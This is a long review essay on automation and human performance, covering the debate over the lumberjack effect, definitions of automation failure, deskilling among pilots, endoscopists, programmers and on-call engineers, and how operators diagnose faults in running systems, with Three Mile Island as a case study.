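The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the other four, two with military personnel, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. With more automation, routine performance improved in the pilot experiment, got worse in one of the military experiments and did not change significantly in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of those three found an effect.

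Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a failure. The 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .14). So by 2014 there was almost no evidence on whether the drawbacks of automation applied to professionals, and the little there was slightly favoured the lumberjack effect.

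Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that real automation can be ranked by degree. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based policies on a simple ranking of automation levels. Several of these airlines dropped the ranking after using it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in many ways that don't form a single order. The meta-analysis avoided this problem by including only experiments whose conditions could be ranked, but cockpit designers also have to deal with the combinations that can't be.

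Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out a long series of steps. Each crew used it at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual work.

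The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small valves over about half an hour. One of them failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open, and the crews were supposed to close a separate block valve to compensate. Later, a disturbance made the relief system operate again. The crews had to close the block valve quickly, or the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall rapidly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

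The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as automation increased. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

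Both sides came to the question with established positions. Wickens and his colleagues were defending their own model, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already described their simulator research as a "road to disillusionment" in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

### What the nuclear experiment tested

The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that a valve failed in the simulator, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support system, for instance when it disappears, recommends wrong steps or fails to report a critical condition. The procedure system in the simulator made no mistake. An aid that still works might well help a crew to manage a broken valve, and a more automated aid might help more.

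Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve did stop the automation, because the conditions for its next step were not met. That makes the failure more relevant than Wickens and colleagues allow. But the automation stopped at the step where the fault was, which may have helped the crews find it. The driver with the sticking brake had a harder task, because the cruise control kept running and hid the fault. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how operators diagnose a plant fault with automated help, but little evidence about how they recover from automation that has misled them.

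The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, had been to how events unfolded, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings made at the end may also reflect what a crew had worked out by then rather than what it knew when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that crews had to deal with the stuck valve throughout the scenario, so they weren't recalling an isolated event. They add that the meta-analysis accepted some very indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to notice an automation error.

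That complaint about the meta-analysis is fair, but it doesn't make the nuclear measure any better. Tao (2021) found the opposite in an experiment on emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With a high level of automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to conclude from the simulator study that automation makes nuclear operators more aware.

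Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews were enough to detect a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding two scenarios from the same series of experiments to the analysis. They again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and calculated that the analysis had a statistical power of .94. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, so a large effect is unlikely in these scenarios, but a small one is still possible.

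The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, consistent with the lumberjack effect, although their measured performance did not decline. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either could be right, but drivers in the Macquarie experiment overestimated their awareness, so operators' reports of losing track deserve some attention even when they perform well.

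The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures. This is true but matters less, because the disputed prediction, that failures become harder to handle, can be tested separately.

The crews also met a stuck relief valve in every scenario, so the failure could have truly surprised them only once. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and report that crews differed widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve, which suggests that most had not learned the answer. Even so, a crew's response to a similar fault the fourth time is weak evidence of how it would respond to the first failure in years of reliable service.

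### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the valve led to a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly, as a breakdown of the support system alone, or so broadly that it included any mistaken belief about automation. They proposed three categories:

- An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
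- A systemic failure arises between connected parts, as when the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down.
- A breakdown in interaction occurs when the design doesn't suit the people using it, as with the hidden route into "open descent" on the Airbus at Bangalore.

Under this definition, the stuck valve in the nuclear simulator counts as an automation failure after all. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason to classify it that way. Engineers may not count a sensor as part of the automation, but operators care about what the automation does for them, so any fault that takes away its help looks to them like an automation failure.

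Van Paassen and colleagues also describe failures in which every component works as designed. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX, the loss of cabin pressure triggered a device that opened the cockpit door, which slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The designers had apparently not foreseen that combination. Van Paassen and colleagues also point out that someone watching the bad sensor in the MAX accidents could have recognised the fault, because the sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. But the pilots' instruments did not show that signal, and MCAS had no way to compare it with the aircraft's motion.

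Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worries that such labels influence what investigators examine after an accident. They are likely to examine the technology if they hear "automation failure" and the operators if they hear "human performance challenges". Neither label directs them to an organisation that knew about a problem and did nothing. Chiou would allow several labels for one event. For example, an operator may be unfamiliar with a system both because the training was poor and because the interface made it hard to learn on the job. That seems better than forcing each accident into one category, especially since most of the accidents described so far had several causes.

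In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argues that researchers should study how whole groups of people and machines respond to failures. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which three-member teams operated a simulated drone and took reconnaissance photographs. When part of a display stopped giving location information, the team members worked around the loss by telling each other what they knew. When the third team member, a person playing an AI, misunderstood requests, the two real participants kept repeating the request or moved on without the photograph. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI ought to know the task better than they did.

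This evidence is some of the most relevant for anyone who supervises an AI agent, although a human played the AI and the participants were new to the task. It suggests that people respond differently to a failed display and a failed teammate, even when both deprive them of something they need. A theory that treats all automation failures alike would miss this difference. Experimenters would probably benefit more from describing exactly what broke, what the automation did next and what the operator could see than from agreeing on a set of labels.

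### What the dispute leaves standing

More recent research has begun to test combinations of automation. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in simulated air traffic control had both simple highlighting of aircraft that might come into conflict and a more automated form of support. The researchers concluded that having both could help when the more automated support failed but the highlighting still worked. Having both could be harmful when the highlighting failed too, apparently because participants had relied on it to know where to look.

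This complicates the advice to keep people in charge of choosing actions. An operator may still make every decision but depend on a machine to flag what needs a decision. An on-call engineer could be in the same position if the alerts and automated repairs use the same telemetry (the measurements and logs a running system produces). One bad data source could then disable the repairs and keep the engineer from noticing.

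Neither side disputes that automation usually improves routine work, or that operators sometimes lose track of it. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that the meta-analysis may support useful predictions about simple tasks. The two sides disagree about professionals in complex systems, a question that Wickens and colleagues themselves call open. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often mention a loss of awareness, which is good evidence that experts can fall out of the loop. But accident reports cannot show whether a less automated aircraft would have been safer, because they leave out the flights on which automation prevented trouble.

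Designers have reason to expect that people who no longer choose actions will find it harder to take over, but there is no reliable estimate yet of how much harder. A better test would give professional crews a long period of reliable automation, then a single failure in which the automation misled them. It would compare at least two degrees of automation, measure routine performance, and check what the crews knew when the automation failed. The nuclear experiment used professional crews and a realistic plant, but its automation did not mislead them.

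## What happens to diagnostic skill when machines handle routine faults

Given time, an operator who has lost track of a plant can catch up by reading its displays, but only if they remember how the plant behaves well enough to interpret the readings. That knowledge fades over months or years of disuse, and even an operator who watches the automation closely may lose it.

### Bainbridge's argument

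The classic paper on this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. To take over, the operator needs manual control skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and awareness of its current state.

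An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process like a novice again. This also makes faults harder to diagnose, because if the process starts swinging after a takeover, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was bad.

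No procedure covers every fault, so operators need to know the process well enough to work out what to try. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. She also argues that people acquire process knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.

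Later researchers called an operator's current picture of the process "situation awareness". Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The lack of a current picture is temporary, but half an hour of reading displays won't make up for missing skill or knowledge.

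Automation takes away the everyday work that gave operators all three. Operators also tend to have to step in when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most operator training.

She also worries about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s, but their successors would never have run a plant by hand. Studies therefore need to test both whether experts lose skills they once had and whether newcomers fail to acquire them. The argument doesn't establish how quickly either happens or which skills suffer most.

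### Airline pilots flying without the automation

Pilots are a good test of the first question because most learned to fly by hand before they spent years supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and scored how well each pilot coped.

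The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off. But when the group flew that way during the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments. Their worst result came when they abandoned a landing with the flight director on and missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with two of 32 with it off.

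Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, and none had practised this recently. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly and flew to it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

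The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would normally warn the crew. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
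| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed the failures, but many still followed the faulty instrument, even though a working one was in view on the other side of the cockpit in the first two cases. In the airspeed failure, nearly all the pilots eventually found the cause. Half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times.

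This pattern fits Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about manual skill. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that anyone had got worse. Navigating by beacon may be harder than holding a course. The test was also harsher than a real flight, because the researchers had told the co-pilot not to point out problems.

An older experiment provides some of the missing evidence. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, then retested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills largely survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch the computer navigate every day.

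Watching the automation might be enough to maintain a pilot's skill if the pilot follows what it is doing. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight during the simulator sessions also made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings (r = .76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the ability to do its job themselves. That is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might also do worse on these tasks without having lost any skill.

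### Doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Comparing doctors' unaided performance over time can show whether they do worse after they have had this help, though the task is visual detection rather than diagnosis of a failing machine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6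 to 10.5).

That would be a large effect for three months, and there are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the study's procedures in the second period as in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but in an independent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

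In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they found without it earlier. Either their own performance fell by more than the AI added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and these results don't show which.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and tested them after the AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, each of whom worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

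| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors did better at the end, but most of that difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Ordinary learning over two years could also have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

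Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without, and Budzyń and colleagues propose that AI may have left them less motivated and less focused. If so, they had become less watchful rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. On the present evidence, a few months of AI help probably doesn't do large, lasting damage to an experienced doctor's ability to recognise adenomas. We can't infer much from either study about the effects of ten years of AI help.

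### Programmers learning with AI

Newcomers may be at greater risk, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

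The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67% (p = .01), according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, in which people had to find and explain errors in code.

Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors. The median participant in that group hit three, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but participants could learn about the library from others, such as a warning that the code had set up an operation and never waited for it to run. People working without AI had to figure out for themselves what that warning meant.

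The experiment assigned access to the assistant at random, so it is good evidence that access lowered the overall score. The evidence on debugging is weaker because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember months later or how they would do on a broken system at work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, weaker programmers may simply have asked for more fixes.

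Two other studies find similar differences. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it supplements practice. Yao had to infer AI use from patterns in the practice records, such as unusually few failed attempts. An on-call engineer who approved an agent's fix without finding out why it worked would be replacing practice in the same way.

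### Do routine incidents train engineers for rare ones?

Many software engineers think diagnostic skill weakens when machines handle routine faults. Most incidents are familiar: a server runs out of disk space, or a new release breaks something and someone reverses it. An engineer who handles enough of these learns where the logs are, what normal traffic looks like and which services depend on which. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that this is how engineers safely develop an intuition for how their systems fail. If AI takes over the routine incidents, engineers will come to the hard ones with less practice.

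Palcuie, who helps keep the Claude models running at Anthropic, raises the same worry in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk. If Claude finds the error and suggests reversing a release, and the engineer approves it and it works, he asks, "What did you learn?" He thinks senior engineers are good at incidents because they have been burnt by earlier ones and have watched other people debug. Junior engineers would not get practice on the easier incidents before meeting a serious one that the model can't fix. Palcuie says he is "genuinely worried" but hasn't made up his mind.

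Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while complex incidents take much longer, which companies could check. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year, of which 90 are routine and take half an hour each, and ten are hard and take two hours each. The average is 39 minutes. If an agent then resolves each routine incident in five minutes, and the out-of-practice engineers take four hours on each hard one, the average falls to 28.5 minutes. A manager who watches only the average would see an improvement. If five engineers share the work, each now handles about two incidents a year instead of 20.

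Neither Kalache nor Palcuie supports the claim with measurements of on-call engineers. The nearest evidence from working programmers is a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), in which respondents reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, when working with AI. These answers are about learning habits and don't show that anyone has become worse at finding faults.

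Companies' ordinary records are unlikely to show whether AI erodes diagnostic skill. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), workplace data mostly show people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure how people form new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. For on-call work, such erosion is a reasonable inference from the evidence on pilots and novice programmers. A team could test it by timing its engineers on unfamiliar faults without AI, before and after an agent takes over the routine ones.

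### Prevention and practice

There is still a good case for handing over the routine work. On-call duty disrupts people's sleep and takes their attention, and Palcuie wants AI to handle the obvious fixes so that engineers can redesign systems to make whole classes of incident impossible. Redesign could also preserve some of the knowledge Bainbridge was concerned about, since engineers can't design out a failure without understanding how it arises. But it gives them less practice at finding an unknown fault quickly.

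Palcuie also sees a problem with his own hope. Engineers woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause, but if an agent deals with the fault every night, they may leave the cause in place.

The other answer is to provide the practice deliberately. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impossible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Kalache recommends simulated outages. He has a commercial interest, since his employer, Rootly, has partnered with another company to offer them, but the suggestion is much older than either company.

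It is less clear that practice on known faults prepares people for unknown ones. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Seven of the 16 pilots in the simulator said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But if rehearsing familiar failures doesn't help with strange ones, handling routine incidents may not help either, and engineers who no longer handle them may be losing less than Kalache fears.

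## How people find a fault while the system keeps running

A mechanic can switch a car off before looking for a fault, but pilots can't stop in mid-air, and nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction. Pilots and plant operators have to look for the fault while the system keeps running, and the readings they rely on change as they look. Some of those changes come from the fault, and others come from the automation's corrections and the operators' own actions.

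### The diagnostic cycle

Operators diagnose a fault in a running system by repeating a cycle. They notice an anomaly, think of possible causes, look for evidence that would distinguish between those causes, act, and revise their explanation as the system responds.

Woods and Patterson (2000) describe a case from NASA's mission control in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. Several minutes after a space shuttle launch, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. The controllers recognised at once that the unit was leaking. They had to decide whether to abort the ascent, and that decision depended on the rate of the leak rather than its cause. A quick calculation showed that the rate was below the limit set in advance, so the shuttle continued to orbit.

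The team had to settle on a plan before the ascent ended. They wanted to protect the power units and be as sure as possible of the diagnosis, but these aims conflicted. They decided to shut down the units in a different order, which would give them more information about the leak. Later they met the engineers who had designed the units, checked their assessment for errors, and reconsidered the plans for docking with the Mir space station and returning to Earth. Some questions they thought they had settled came up again.

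The steps didn't happen in order. The controllers made their most important decision before they knew the cause, and one of their tests also changed the system. They had advantages that operators often lack: a clear symptom, a limit worked out beforehand, and colleagues who could follow events by listening to the same voice channels.

### Acting before the cause is known

Mitigation competes with diagnosis for the operator's time and can also make it harder, because mitigation means changing the system quickly and a fault is easier to find if nobody changes anything. An operator who makes two changes at once may fix the problem without learning which one worked. If the problem gets worse, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault has grown or one of the changes was a mistake. Woods and Patterson list separating the effects of a fault from the effects of the response among the tasks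 that pile up during an anomaly.

Bainbridge says the right response depends on how fast the process can fail. If operators can safely leave it running for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening before shutting it down. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. In between, operators may be able to "buy time" with actions they have practised until they hardly need to think about them.

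Operators can most easily gain time to find a fault when one action is safe whatever the cause. A driver whose car is losing speed on a hill can pull over without knowing whether the engine or a brake is at fault. Gaining time is much harder when the likely causes call for opposite actions. A reactor operator must reduce the water if there is too much coolant but add water if there is too little, so a wrong guess makes things worse.

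### A leak that automation hides

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that operators can see the trend only when it is beyond control. For example, if automatic control hides a leak in a water tank, operators lose time they could have used to diagnose it.

Suppose an automatic valve keeps the tank full by adding up to 20 litres a second, and water leaves only through the leak. The leak starts at nothing and grows by 1 litre a second each minute. For the first twenty minutes, the valve replaces all the water lost and the level stays normal.

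After that, the leak outruns the refill. When t more minutes have passed, the tank is losing t litres a second more than it receives, or 60t litres a minute. Adding up this loss from the twentieth minute onwards gives a total of 30t² litres. An alarm sounds when the tank is 500 litres low, and the plant has to shut down when it is 2,000 litres low:

30t² = 500, so t = 4.1 minutes

30t² = 2,000, so t = 8.2 minutes

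The operator therefore has about 4.1 minutes between the alarm and the shutdown limit, although the leak began 24 minutes before the alarm. An alarm on the refill flow would give much more warning.

| What sets off the alarm | Minutes since the leak began | Minutes left before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Refill reaches 5 litres a second | 5 | 23.2 |
| Refill reaches 10 litres a second | 10 | 18.2 |
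| Tank is 500 litres low | 24.1 | 4.1 |

The refill did not shorten the warning from the level alarm. Without the refill, the tank would have been 500 litres low after 4.1 minutes and 2,000 litres low 4.1 minutes later. The refill added twenty minutes, but the operator couldn't use them without knowing about the leak. When the level alarm sounded, the leak was about six times as large as it would have been at the same alarm without the refill.

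Investigating is now risky too. An operator who sees the level falling might suspect the refill valve and close it to check. With no refill to offset it, the leak of about 24 litres a second would empty the remaining 1,500 litres in about a minute. Opening a second supply would be safer, but if it brought the level back to normal, the operator would lose the falling trend that showed how fast the leak was growing.

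In a real plant, watching the refill is harder than the example suggests. If the tank also supplied a factory, the refill might reach 10 litres a second on any busy morning. A useful alarm would have to compare the water going in with the water the factory should be using. A badly set one would go off so often that people would start to ignore it. Bainbridge advised that automatic controls should also monitor the things they control for unusual movement. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual failure is hard to notice.

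### Escalation and alarm floods

A fault in a connected system usually spreads. If a tank runs low, a pump may stop and the machine it cools may overheat, and each event may set off several alarms. Operators call the result an alarm flood. Every alarm can be correct, but an alarm shows only that a value has crossed a limit, not why. The operator has to work out which of a hundred alarms came from the original fault rather than its effects.

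This is one example of the escalation principle, that the worse a problem gets, the more work it makes for the people dealing with it. Woods and Patterson give other examples. The operator has more readings to watch and more possible causes to consider. Other people need to know what is happening, and some of them know things the operator needs to know. Plans that assumed a healthy system have to change.

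Woods and Patterson use the principle to explain why earlier diagnostic expert systems disappointed their users. These programs worked out a diagnosis and then explained it once, at the end. The explanation could arrive while the operator was testing other causes or watching the effect of a repair, and the operator then had to compare it with the other data too. Many operators ignored the programs. The nuclear industry had already tried to automate fault diagnosis with simpler methods in the early 1980s, and gave up when the systems made the overload worse. People who work on a problem together usually explain their reasoning as they go, so their colleagues don't have to catch up all at once.

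The evidence for the principle comes mostly from watching people deal with real and simulated incidents, rather than from experiments that measured the rising demands. Woods and Patterson argue that designers miss the problem because escalating incidents are uncommon and operators quietly stop using tools that get in their way. This is believable, but it makes the principle harder to test, because a lack of reported problems could mean either that a tool works or that people have learned to avoid it.

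### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., pumps began to stop at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) traced what followed, at first almost second by second.

The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened as designed to release the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed about five seconds later, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

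A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

Within minutes about 100 alarms had gone off. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A second fault was that two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed, for reasons the Commission never established. After eight minutes somebody discovered that no water was getting through, and Faust opened the valves. The diagnosis was correct, but the closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, and finding them mainly added to the confusion.

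The operators judged how much coolant they had by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising while the pressure fell, and they concluded there was too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Two large pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. After roughly two and a half minutes, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators also began draining coolant.

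The automation had been right. As the pressure dropped, the coolant started to boil, and steam in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there kept rising because the reactor was losing water, but each rise seemed to confirm that the reactor had too much. According to the Commission, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps running.

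Psychologists call this fixation, which means holding on to a first explanation despite later evidence against it. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a reason to discount some of the contrary evidence. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered a reading of about 230°F, and records show that the temperature reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, and Zewe expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened normally.

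Other signs were harder to explain. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Soon after five o'clock, the pumps that pushed coolant through the reactor began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators shut them down to prevent damage. That was sensible if the pumps were the problem, but it stopped the forced flow of coolant through an overheating reactor.

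The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak, but it isn't clear why they closed it. An engineer from the company that supplied the reactor had asked about that valve in a phone call shortly after six. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to do. In the first two accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent the past two hours working from the first explanation. In the third, the crew tried the valve without having diagnosed the leak.

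Even then, nobody restored the full flow of water for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the reactor's core may have been uncovered. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures started the trouble and helped hide the plant's real condition. It also found that poor training left the staff unprepared, and that their wrong decisions made a minor incident much worse.

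### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, American nuclear plants mostly organised their emergency procedures by event. Operators first had to identify the kind of accident, such as a broken coolant pipe or a leak in a steam generator. They then followed the instructions for that kind of accident, which were the wrong ones if they had misidentified it.

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to write procedures based on symptoms. Operators following these procedures check a short list of functions that keep the plant safe in any accident, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. They restore whichever function is failing, and look for the cause as they go or afterwards. At Three Mile Island, operators following such a rule would have kept the water pumps running as long as the coolant was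 close to boiling, whatever they believed about the relief valve.

This approach lets engineers do some of the diagnosis before an accident, during the months they spend writing the procedure. They have time to work out which readings distinguish a reactor with too much water from one with too little, though they can still choose the wrong readings. The operators at Three Mile Island were following a symptom, the level in the pressurizer, and it misled them because it did not measure what they thought it did. Someone still has to find the stuck valve eventually, but symptom-based procedures give operators more time to do that and make a wrong guess less dangerous.

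### What surprise does to a trained response

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested whether surprise alone makes it harder for people to remember to use a procedure in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flight hours, practised recovering from stalls in a simulator. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

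Each pilot then went through the same stall twice. In one case, they knew it would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had told them that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, the researchers asked the pilot to rate any feelings of sickness on a scale displayed low in the cockpit. While the pilot was looking at it, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

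The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part correctly.

| Part of the procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Started by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

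No pilot did better on these measures when surprised. The average time before the first response rose from 2.02 seconds to 4.12. Landman and colleagues' explanation is that people understand a situation through a "frame", a set of related knowledge and procedures. A pilot who is thinking about illusions has to abandon that frame before the stall procedure comes to mind. This takes effort, and one pilot said he "had to switch".

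Landman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the delay must have come from looking away. The late start may also have affected the other scores. The simulated aircraft tended to drop one wing as it stalled, so a pilot who reacted later could have faced a steeper roll and tried to correct it while lowering the nose. This counted as failing to lower the nose first. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of surprise and distraction more clearly than the effect of surprise alone. But the two often occur together in real cockpits, and several pilots said the distraction was realistic.

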